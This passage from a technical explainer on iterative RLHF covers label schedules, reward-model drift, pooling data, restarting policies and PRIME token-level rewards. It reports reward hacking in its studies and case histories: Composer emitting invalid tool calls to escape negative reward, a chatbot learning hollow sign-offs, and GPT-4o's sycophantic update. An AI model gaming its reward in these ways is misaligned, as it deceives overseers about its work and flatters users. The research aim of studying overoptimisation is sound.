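Now let s = 0.3, so the judge comes to favour whatever the policy does, and keep some outside labels, with g = 0.5. The error no longer cycles. At b = 0.1, once p and w settle into a steady pattern, both grow by 5% a step and double about every 14 steps. Slowing the judge tenfold, to b = 0.01, cuts the growth to 0.9% a step, so the error doubles about every 79 steps. Over 100 steps, the error grows about 130-fold with the faster judge and 2.4-fold with the slower one. A short run with a slow judge could finish before anyone noticed the problem, but the error would still become large in a longer run.

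The condition for stability follows from a simple balance. The policy stops changing when w = kp, so p = w/k. At that level, the judge's learning from the policy adds to w in proportion to sw/k, and outside labels reduce it in proportion to gw. The labels win if g > s/k, that is, if

kg > s.

Neither step size appears in the condition, so for positive s and small steps, changing a or b affects how fast the error grows or shrinks, but not whether it grows or shrinks. The condition is the same if the models are updated in turn rather than together. In the example, g must exceed 1.5, three times its earlier value. With g = 2 the error shrinks, but more slowly when the judge learns slowly.

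| Judge's reaction to the policy (s) | Judge's step size (b) | Outside labels (g) | Result | Factor per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.1 | 0 | Cycles shrink | 0.975 |
| −1 | 0.3 | 0 | Cycles grow | 1.025 |
| −1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Cycles shrink | 0.957 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Shared error grows | 1.050 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.5 | Shared error grows | 1.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | Shared error shrinks | 0.982 |
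| 0.3 | 0.01 | 2 | Shared error shrinks | 0.996 |

In this model, slowing the judge stops the chasing but only delays a shared error, while enough outside labels fix both problems. Slowing the judge is therefore a reasonable response to visible swings, but the end of the swings is not evidence that the judge is right.

The amount of outside labeling needed to stop the shared error depends heavily on the KL pull, k. If k falls from 0.2 to 0.02, that amount rises from 1.5 to 15, and if k is zero, no amount is enough. Developers who train without a KL penalty would have to reduce s itself, for example by replacing the judge's self-generated labels with outside ones instead of just adding outside labels.

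### What the linear model leaves out

The equations put no limit on p or w, whereas real answers have a maximum length and many judges have a top score. With such limits, growing cycles would eventually level off at some fixed size, and a shared error would stop growing once nearly every answer contained it. The model also has no variable for true quality, so it can show an error disappearing but not whether the policy has become more useful.

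The mathematical model also follows only one feature. A real policy that loses its reward for padding may turn to flattery and then to invented citations, without going back to padding. Each flaw would rise and fall once, which would look like progress if only that flaw were measured. The value of s would also differ between flaws. A judge might overcorrect for length, which is easy to see, while learning to reward a confident tone that also sways its labellers, so one run could show chasing and a shared error at the same time. In a real run, nobody knows s, g or k in these units, and the thresholds can't be converted into learning rates.

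The largest simplification is probably holding g constant, which assumes that outside labels always correct how the judge scores padding, however the policy writes. A comparison can correct this only if one answer is more padded than the other. Once the policy pads every answer equally, g falls to zero for padding, even if labellers still compare the answers accurately.

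## Running repeated rounds of fresh human labels

In each round, developers sample answers from the current policy, people compare them, a reward model trains on the comparisons, and the policy trains against the new reward model. The next round starts with answers from the updated policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, names two main difficulties: the cost and complexity of collecting comparisons, and the need to collect them on answers from the model in training. The need for fresh answers adds to the cost and complexity because developers have to keep buying labels as the policy changes.

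### What happened when all the labels came first

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran this loop with agents that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better one. Meanwhile, the agent kept training on the reward model's predictions, and the reward model kept training on all the comparisons so far. With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as when they trained on the true reward. One of them learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

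The researchers also tried collecting every comparison at the beginning of training. The labels came from the game's true score, so they contained no human error. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and its volleys went on indefinitely. The early clips came from an untrained player, which probably lost many points and won few, so they taught the reward model only part of the game. The result is clean evidence that correct labels can fail because they cover the wrong behaviour, although it comes from video games rather than text.

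### Which answers to show

The simplest choice is to sample every answer from the latest policy. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's models and choose between two responses at each turn. They worried that using only the latest policy would make the data less varied, because reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers a policy gives, so they deployed several snapshots at once, from different points in training and different rounds. For Meta's *Llama 2* models (2023), the two answers in each pair came from different model variants, sampled with different degrees of randomness. Answers from two snapshots are also more likely to differ in a fault such as padding than two answers from one snapshot, so such pairs may be better at exposing it.

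Mixing snapshots also measures progress with little extra labelling. Meta's developers sampled from both the new and the previous model in the next round of labelling, then used the same comparisons to train the judge and check whether the new model was better. Similarly, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) regularly showed labellers two answers from the initial model and two from the current policy, and tracked how often the policy's answers won.

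Developers can also choose which pairs people label based on how much the judge might learn from them. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different resamplings of the data, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing at random, possibly because predictions also differ on pairs that are simply hard to judge.

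Close pairs are a growing problem as the policy improves. The final helpfulness judge for *Llama 2* agreed with labellers 80.7% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they were unsure or saw a negligible difference. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons with the weakest preference. Meta's developers kept them and added a margin m to the judge's loss:

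loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m).

The margin is larger for stronger preferences, so the judge has to score two answers further apart when people clearly prefer one. The margin raised average accuracy only from 62.5% to 63.0%.

The question put to labellers also matters. Ziegler and colleagues at first asked for grades from 1 to 10, but the grades drifted during training as labellers got used to the changing policy. Comparisons avoid that problem. To collect data on harmful requests, Bai and colleagues asked people to provoke the model and pick the more harmful of its two responses. The judge learned from these labels what to avoid but little about what a good reply would look like, and more labels of the same kind would not have filled that gap. Many early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

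### How many labels, and how often

A policy often changes fastest early in training, which is a reason to collect more labels then. Christiano and colleagues reduced the labelling rate in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so after twice as many steps people answered half as many questions per unit of time. Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and used an explicit schedule. Before the policy wrote answer number n out of N = 2 million, the number of labels had to reach

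l(n) = l₀ + (L − l₀)(1 − (1 − n/N)²),

where l₀ is the number collected before training and L is the final total, up to 60,000 for summaries. Halfway through the run, three-quarters of the labels beyond the initial ones had to be in, and training paused if they were late. The researchers retrained the judge 19 times during the run, at equal intervals in the number of labels. About half of the retrainings therefore fell in the first 30% of the run.

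Meta's 14 weekly batches grew instead, from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. They totaled about 1.4 million, and the last four supplied 55% of them. The batches grew mainly because more annotators joined and existing ones became faster. The larger batches also helped because a judge needs more comparisons when the answers are harder to tell apart. Meta trained five successive versions of the policy, with an average of nearly three new batches for each. Anthropic's weekly updates used only 22,000 comparisons over about five weeks. All these teams trained each new judge on old labels as well as new ones.

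Continuous collection was hard to run. In Ziegler and colleagues' system, labelling, judge training and policy training depended on one another, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run. Labels also had to come back quickly, and by the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the judge. The company checked workers with hidden test questions made from the initial model's answers, but these became easier to recognise as the policy's own answers changed.

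One bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so with the reward reversed the policy soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a run.

Their main conclusion was that it is better to work in batches, freezing the judge while the policy trains and then collecting the next set of labels. That leaves time to check the labels before using them. Both Anthropic and Meta later collected labels weekly. Computation does not have to limit this schedule, since the PPO stage for Meta's 70-billion-parameter policy took roughly 18 to 37 hours (200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each). But longer rounds leave the judge more out of date and can bring back chasing, as in the small model of the previous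 section.

### Whether fresh labels made better policies

Ziegler and colleagues compared policies trained with the same number of human labels, collected either during training or entirely on outputs from the initial model. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy with fresh labels in 64% of cases according to the detailed results, although the introduction gives 71%. For news articles, the figure was 65%. Fresh labels made no clear difference for continuing stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, tasks that needed only about 5,000 labels.

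Each of these results comes from a single training run, and runs varied widely. On the Reddit posts, a policy trained with 60,000 labels lost to one trained with 30,000 in 60% of comparisons. The advantage of fresh labels for summaries is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

Bai and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with two policies trained on equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the initial model. The other used about 15,000 of these, 15,000 from a model that picked the best of several samples according to an early judge, and 15,000 from the weekly updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This result supports labelling better answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of weekly updates, because the second policy's data also included the best-of-several samples. The researchers also thought their crowdworkers had probably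 improved during the project, so the later labels may have been more accurate.

*Llama 2* has no such comparison. To check for overoptimisation, its developers also scored the policy with a second judge trained on public data, and the two judges' scores did not diverge. They suggest that the repeated updates may have helped. GPT-4 and human raters both rated the model less favourably than the developers' own judge did. GPT-4 preferred the final version to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. Human raters, on a different set of prompts, preferred the largest model to ChatGPT 36% of the time and judged the two equal 31.5% of the time.

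### Labels from people using the product

Users are a cheaper source of fresh labels, since they react to a model's answers while doing their own work. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can add to a response from Meta's chatbot. About one message in 1,000 received a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million responses to predict which ones would receive a heart, counting every response without one as a negative example.

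Across ten versions of the chatbot, the judge's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. None of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the result is little evidence of how accurate the judge would remain once models were optimised against it. The researchers then trained policies with 70 billion parameters against this judge alongside separate judges for helpfulness and safety. With a small weight on hearts, the rate rose by 9.7%, and with three times that weight it rose by 28%. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the larger increase is about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages.

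Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both cases. When the researchers pushed the reward for hearts too far, the policy began ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts to end a conversation warmly, which probably explains these sign-offs. The judge also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. The experiment used a judge trained on past reactions, and newer reactions would have corrected the sign-offs only if users had stopped giving them hearts.

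Cursor, which makes a code editor, has used much shorter rounds. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Deploying a new version of the model and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion's average score is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 25%.

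This scheme has no learned judge that could become outdated. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

The reward for the company's coding agent, Composer, comes from how users respond to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they released new versions as often as every five hours. In live tests, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. But Composer also exploited gaps in the rules that turned users' behaviour into reward. The pipeline originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call (a malformed instruction to read a file or run a command), so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by producing invalid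 calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no negative reward for code it hadn't written. Fresh data did not remove either behaviour, and the developers had to change how they calculated the reward.

### When the labellers are wrong

Fresh labels can also carry a bias that the labellers share. In an early example, Ziegler and colleagues told labellers judging summaries to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. The policy trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles.

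Copying did keep the summaries accurate. The researchers checked two sets of 30 summaries and found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. But they had wanted the policy to learn a broader idea of quality. They suspected that some labellers were using copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. If so, labelling the policy's newest answers would only have reinforced the copying.

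The small model from the previous section can include such a bias. Suppose the labellers like some padding, so their labels pull w, the judge's reward for padding, towards a positive value w₀ instead of zero. If the judge doesn't also learn from the policy's own habits (s = 0), w settles at w₀ and padding settles at w₀/k. With w₀ = 0.2 and a KL pull of k = 0.2, padding settles at 1. The weight of the labels, g, affects only how quickly the two models reach these values.

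In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began a full rollback three days later.

The training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so newer ratings from the same users would probably have had the same bias. OpenAI had also used fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations. It didn't separate the effects of these changes from that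 of the ratings, so it's unclear from this case how much of the problem the ratings caused.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and their ratings, choices between answers and use of the model suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision. It has since added tests for sycophancy and said that concerns about behaviour can block a release even when the measured results look good.

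OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days after the release, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That may be difficult. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, are much harder to predict from individual responses. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to remain users, but training on hearts still produced the empty sign-offs.

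Labelling may also become less reliable as answers improve. Bai and colleagues' final judge agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between answers from the initial model, 70% for the model that picked its best sample, and 67% for the updated policies. For *Llama 2*, the share of pairs that labellers rated as nearly equal rose sharply over the batches. Both trends are consistent with labellers becoming less accurate, but they could also occur if labellers remained careful and the answers became more similar. Neither trend measures labellers' accuracy on answers whose quality is known.

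There is more direct evidence that labellers miss faults. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of 320 comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Crowdworkers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, although checking a link takes seconds and they had been told in the instructions that lying isn't helpful.

Additional labels can average out random mistakes. The largest judge in that study agreed with the researchers slightly more often than did the crowdworkers whose labels trained it. If people independently compare the same two answers and each is right 75% of the time, about 12 labels are enough, on average, to put the majority two standard errors from an even split. At 60% accuracy, it takes 96. If people prefer the better answer only 45% of the time, about 400 labels will, on average, produce a majority for the worse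 answer that is also two standard errors from an even split.

Asking labelers a different question may help more than repeating the same one. Ziegler and colleagues suggest having people describe or correct what is wrong with a summary instead of choosing the best of several. Two people may disagree about which fault matters most but still agree that both faults are real.

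## What to carry from one round of labels to the next

After a round of labelling and training, developers have a set of comparisons, a judge and a policy, and must decide what to carry into the next round. They can train the new judge on every comparison so far or only on the newest ones, and use it to score answers alone or together with earlier judges. They can continue training the policy from its current weights or restart from the weights it had before reinforcement learning.

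### A simulated test of the three choices

Wolf and colleagues compared these options over four rounds, using a gold judge with 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the judges it trained against had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. In each round, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold judge picked the better one. The researchers then trained a new judge, always from the same starting checkpoint, and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds and had the gold judge score answers to 2,000 held-out prompts.

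The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so a policy with a KL divergence of 200 lost 0.02 points. This did little to prevent overoptimisation, and in the first round the policy's gold score fell below zero beyond a divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from their original weights kept a positive gold score even at such divergences, whether the judge had trained on all the labels or only some of them. Improvements became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

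With each round, the judge's average score moved closer to the gold judge's. But when the researchers put the two judges' scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions, they found that the distributions diverged again as the policy moved far from its starting point. Two judges can therefore have similar average scores and still disagree about the highest-scoring answers, which matter most to the policy's training.

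More rounds might not remove the remaining overoptimisation. A theory of models that influence their own training data gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable judge, one that further retraining would not change. One condition is that a small change in the judge causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally doesn't satisfy this condition.

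### Pooling labels and combining judges

Judges trained on all the comparisons so far produced the best policies, with the clearest advantage at divergences between 50 and 200. Two alternatives used only 1,000 comparisons, either the newest ones or a sample drawn equally from every round. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the newest comparisons. By the fourth round, the judge trained on all the data had 4,000 comparisons, so its advantage probably came more from the amount of data than from its variety.

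That advantage may be smaller for a team with more labels. Gao and colleagues found that judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and Wolf's alternatives to pooling trained judges on fewer than that. Pooling also means that each judge takes more compute to train than the last. Over four equal rounds, the judges process ten batches of labels (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) instead of four.

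In their tiny-network simulation, Gauthier and colleagues tested how many labelled samples the judge should keep over a much longer run. The judge received five new samples at each of 4,000 steps. When it kept only the latest 1, 50 or 500, the policy could still settle far from the best answer. When it kept all of them, the policy ended up close to the best answer. A larger judge largely avoided the problem while keeping only 50 samples. This may be because a small judge with a short memory starts to overrate old answers again, which lets the policy return to an earlier fault.

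A production system also needed new labels, though its judges lost little accuracy on old ones. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters in social chats. Each judge trained on all the comparisons collected by then. The table gives the accuracy of four successive judges on four batches of comparisons between replies to fixed conversations.

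| Newest labels in the judge's training | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each judge did much worse on the next batch than on the batches it had trained on. For annotators' own conversations with the model, accuracy on the next batch was only 50% to 55%. Adding the new labels to the training data closed most of the gap without reducing accuracy on older batches. The comparison includes no judge trained only on the newest labels, so it can't show how much pooling old and new labels helped.

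Nie and colleagues say their batches didn't conflict because they kept the labelling guidelines nearly the same throughout. Pooling batches is riskier if the guidelines have changed. If developers discover that labellers have been rewarding flattery, for example, every new judge will keep learning to reward it from the old comparisons until someone removes or relabels them.

Combining the judges was less useful than pooling their data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the judges so far, averaging their weights to make a single judge, and using the lowest score any of them gave. With 70-million-parameter judges, neither kind of averaging clearly improved on using the newest judge alone. With 160-million-parameter judges, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved substantially and came close to pooling by the fourth round. Both methods require running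 every judge on every answer.

Keeping old judges can also bring back mistakes that later training corrected. Suppose the first judge scores an answer with invented citations at 0.9, and the newest judge, which has learned to spot them, scores it at 0.2. Averaging the two gives 0.55, which undoes half the correction. Using the lowest score keeps the correction, but then an outdated judge can give a low score to a good answer of a kind it wasn't trained on, and that score will stand.

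### Restarting the policy or continuing

Restarting the policy from its original weights was the most robust choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised in the first two rounds, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted, with judges trained on the same kind of mixed sample, improved every round.

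The researchers also tried a compromise, starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final weights. Performance improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger judge, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover. New labels had improved the judge in these runs without undoing what the policy had already learned.

Wolf and colleagues blame the continued policies' failure on a loss of randomness. After long training, a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, so the next judge has few better alternatives to reward. The two-equation model from earlier suggests another reason. Without a KL pull (k = 0), the amount of padding doesn't change when the judge merely stops rewarding it (w = 0). In these experiments the pull was tiny, and it drew each continued policy towards its state at the start of the current round, when it already had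 the flaws.

Restarting also has a drawback, because each round has to repeat the policy's earlier progress. One way to avoid this is to pass on good answers instead of weights. Nie and colleagues start each of their models with supervised training of Llama 3.1 70B, partly on answers that the judge rated highest among samples from several models. They rebuild this set of answers from recent conversations for every version.

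The developers overoptimised their twelfth version against its judge. The judge preferred it to the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones, and a measure of user engagement fell by 2.9%. The next three versions recovered. Restarting may have helped, but the developers had also changed the labelling guidelines and the mix of training data, and had begun to limit how far each version could raise the judge's score.

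*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) describes a method that uses comparisons only to edit the training data. If a comparison favours the model's answer over the existing example, the answer replaces the example, and a new model is then trained from scratch on the edited data. With unreliable comparisons, this worked better than direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preferred and rejected answers without a separate judge. A bad comparison still puts a bad example into the data, but the next round doesn't start from the weights trained on it.

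### What extra rounds should buy

Gao and colleagues extended their single-round law, R(d) = d(α − β log d), to k rounds by making two assumptions. The coefficients α and β stay the same in every round, and the distances add up, so a policy that ends at distance d covers d/k in each round. One round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k rounds gain

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Splitting the same distance into k rounds therefore adds βd log k.

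With the illustrative values α = 0.7 and β = 0.2, a single round to d = 20 gains 2.02. Splitting it into four rounds adds 0.2 × 20 × log 4, or about 5.5, for a total of 7.56. Calculating the rounds separately gives the same total, since each round to d = 5 gains 5 × (0.7 − 0.2 × log 5) = 1.89. Some of the improvement comes merely from not going too far in one round, since a single round that stops at its peak, near d = 12.2, already gains 2.44. Each extra round also adds less than the one before. The second adds 2.77, and the fourth adds only 1.15.

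The extra rounds leave the αd term unchanged. Gao and colleagues link this term to random error in the judge. If the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, then choosing high-scoring answers partly means choosing answers whose scores were raised by noise. If quality and noise are normally distributed with variances of 1 and 0.25, each extra point of score brings, on average, 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 points of quality. A new judge that is just as noisy has the same ratio, however recent its labels are.

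Labels on the newest answers can reduce the β term, since it mostly reflects failures on unfamiliar answers. Neither term covers mistakes by labellers, because the gold judge is right by definition.

The coefficients probably don't stay constant. If developers pool the labels, each judge has more data than the last, which should lower β. But better answers are harder to tell apart, and a better policy has less left to gain. When Gao and colleagues compared two policy sizes, the larger policy improved less over its starting point. The formula also can't hold for very many short rounds, because it predicts that gains grow without limit as k rises. The researchers expected it to fail below some minimum distance per round. They did not test either assumption.

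Wolf and colleagues' best results don't test the formula, because their best policies restarted each round, so their distances did not accumulate from round to round. With a restart, any benefit has to come from a better judge. To gain 7.56 in a single run to d = 20, the fourth judge in the example would need a β of about 0.107 instead of 0.2.

The formula describes a policy that keeps its weights from one round to the next, which was the least successful option in Wolf's study. But the rounds in that study were long enough for the policy to pass its peak, and the predicted benefit comes from short rounds that end before the peak. A team that wants to continue from the previous weights should therefore stop each round early.

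### One batch of labels or several

With a fixed number of labels, more rounds mean fewer new labels for each judge. If the team in the example doesn't pool labels across rounds, β will probably rise. Four rounds to d = 5 still beat the best single round as long as β stays below about 0.36, assuming α doesn't change. Pooling makes it safer to split the labels across rounds, since the last judge still trains on all of them.

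*Efficient Exploration at Scale* compares several ways of using labels to train a policy with 9 billion parameters, with a larger model simulating the labellers. In the one-batch version, all the labels were for the initial policy's answers. In the periodic version, the researchers restarted both models after every 25,600 comparisons and trained the judge on all the labels so far. In the continuous version, they updated both models slightly after every 64 comparisons, without restarting them.

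The best continuous version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match one-batch training on 200,000. The researchers used the best checkpoint from the one-batch run, so overoptimisation late in that run doesn't explain the difference. But the best continuous version also used the judge's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare, so the tenfold reduction in labels doesn't come from timing alone. The researchers project that a million labels would match a billion used in one batch, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

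This continuous training, with the added reward constant described earlier, shows that policies don't always need to restart. It used much smaller steps between labels than Wolf and colleagues did.

Smaller batches seem to help mainly when the labels from one batch guide the choice of the next. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) tests ways of choosing comparisons for a judge. Its proposed methods worked better and were more stable with small batches, while other methods showed no clear trend.

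In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first had a language model label all the comparisons. They trained a judge on these labels and used its scores to find the labels most likely to be wrong, which people corrected over several rounds. On two datasets, the final labels were about as accurate as those from full human labelling, with 6% to 7% of the human work. Because the answers came from existing datasets rather than a changing policy, the saving came from choosing what people labelled.

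When the policy does change, developers must also choose which of its answers to label. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that repeated training usually relies on the policy's own randomness for variety, so later rounds may spend many labels on similar answers. *PILAF* (2025) samples answers using both the current policy and the reference model. In a second round of DPO, this method reached the same final reward as other sampling methods in around 40% less training time. All the runs started from the same first-round policy, so the difference came from the second round alone.

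### Fresh samples and stored samples

Sampling new answers during training helps even when the judge never changes. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, using either answers all stored before training or new ones sampled as the policy changed. An answer checker ranked the answers to math problems, and a frozen reward model ranked those to ordinary user requests.

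On Math500, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with stored answers and to 58.7% with new answers at every step. Sampling from an updated policy only every 100 steps did just as well, at 58.9%. The gap between stored and new answers was larger on AlpacaEval, which tests responses to general instructions and uses a language model as grader. The win rate was 53.2% with stored answers, 81.6% with a refresh every ten steps and 83.1% with one at every step. Win rates were lower with GPT-4o as a second grader, but stored answers still did much worse.

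Some of the benefit credited to updating the judge may therefore come from training the policy on its own recent answers. A fair test of new labels would give both arms fresh samples and update the judge in only one. The results also suggest that fresh samples aren't needed at every step, although even a refresh every 100 steps is far more frequent than most rounds of human labelling.

Stored prompts can also become outdated, because in a chat they include the model's earlier replies. Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and one on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the policy trained on the latest conversations scored 10.6% higher on how much users engaged with it and 1.6% higher on how many engaged. Old comparisons were still useful for training the judge, however.

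## Updating step-by-step rewards from final answers: PRIME and its successors

Human comparisons are slow to collect, which limits how often developers can update a judge. When a problem has a checkable answer, a program can label every rollout immediately, so developers can update the judge on each batch. But these labels don't identify which step of a solution went wrong, and a process reward model has to score the steps. PRIME, which Cui and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains the judge on final-answer labels alone and uses it to score every token.

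### What step labels cost

The usual automatic way to label a step is to cut the solution off after that step, have a model finish it several times, and check the final answers. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ten-step solution finished eight times from each step, which takes 80 extra answers. In the paper's experiments, collecting labels this way took about 39 times as much compute as training a judge on whole answers. PRIME trains on up to 1,024 rollouts at a time, so at 80 extra answers per rollout, it would need up to about 82,000 extra answers before every update.

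These labels are also noisy. One rule marks a step as good if any ending is correct, which overrates steps that the model recovered from by luck. Another scores a step by the share of correct endings, which underrates a sound step in a problem the model usually fails. Both kinds of label depend on the model that wrote the endings, so they become outdated as the policy changes.

### How a whole-answer loss gives token scores

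Yuan and colleagues' judge is itself a language model. It scores a token by comparing the probability it gives that token with the probability a fixed reference model gives it:

r = β log(π_judge / π_ref).

Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Here β only sets the scale of the judge's scores and is separate from the weight of the KL penalty. The score R of a whole answer is the sum of its token scores, and σ(R) is the predicted chance that the answer is correct. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

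loss = −c log σ(R) − (1 − c) log(1 − σ(R)),

where c is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

With β = 0.05, a token scores 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035, if the judge assigns it twice the probability that the reference model does. If the log ratios of an answer's tokens add up to 20, the answer scores 1.0 and its predicted chance of being correct is 0.73.

The loss depends only on the sum of an answer's token scores, so a single answer pushes all of them in the same direction by the same amount. Differences between token scores come from comparing answers. Suppose two solutions share their first three steps, and then one of them drops a minus sign. If the judge is untrained, the correct solution pushes the shared steps' scores up as much as the wrong one pushes them down, so the scores change mainly from the point where the solutions diverge.

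Yuan and colleagues also prove a general result. If Q is the sum of the token scores so far, then

Q = β log E[exp(R/β)],

where the average E is over all the ways the reference model might finish the answer. This holds because the judge's probabilities for all possible endings add up to one. Q always lies between the mean and the maximum of the final scores, and each token's score is the change in Q when that token is added.

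The formula relates the judge's scores only to one another, so it does not ensure that they are accurate. For example, if the judge overrates answers with neat headings, Q will rise at the first neat heading.

It also limits how high scores can go. Q is zero before the first token, so exp(R/β) must average one over the reference model's answers. At most about two in a billion of those answers can therefore have log ratios summing to 20 or more. A policy that has moved far from the reference model can produce answers with such scores, but σ(R) is generally safer for ranking answers than as a probability. Ranking is enough for training the policy, which depends on differences between answers to the same prompt.

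### PRIME's training loop

Cui and colleagues first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 230,000 worked answers. The policy, the judge and the reference model all began as copies of the result. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 prompts.
2. A checker gives each mathematical answer 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. For code, the score is the share of tests passed.
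3. A filter keeps only prompts on which the policy's accuracy falls within a middle range.
4. The judge scores every token of the remaining answers.
5. The judge trains on those answers, using the checker's results as labels.
6. The checker's results and the judge's token scores are combined into an advantage for each token.
7. The policy trains on these advantages with PPO's clipped update.

The filter keeps the advantages computed from the checker's reward from collapsing to zero, and it gives the judge a more even mix of correct and incorrect answers to learn from.

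Without discounting of later rewards, the advantage of token t is

A(t) = (c − c̄) + Σ (r(s) − r̄), summed over tokens s from t to the end.

Here c̄ is the average result for the other three answers to the prompt, and r̄ is the average token score for those answers. If one of four answers is correct, the checker's part is 1 for that answer and −0.33 for each of the others. The judge's part varies within an answer. For example, if an answer has 200 tokens that each score 0.005, and r̄ is 0.003, the judge's part adds 0.4 at the first token and 0.002 at the last.

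PRIME trains the judge at a learning rate of 1e-6, twice the policy's 5e-7, and uses no KL penalty. In the earlier two-equation model, training without this penalty needed enough outside labels to stop the swings from growing. PRIME has an outside label for every rollout the judge trains on.

### What updating the judge added

After 240 steps, PRIME's policy averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for a policy trained only on the checker's results. The starting model scored 28.8%. PRIME reached the same training reward as the checker-only run in 40% as many steps. PRIME's training continued to step 592, where the policy averaged 43.9%.

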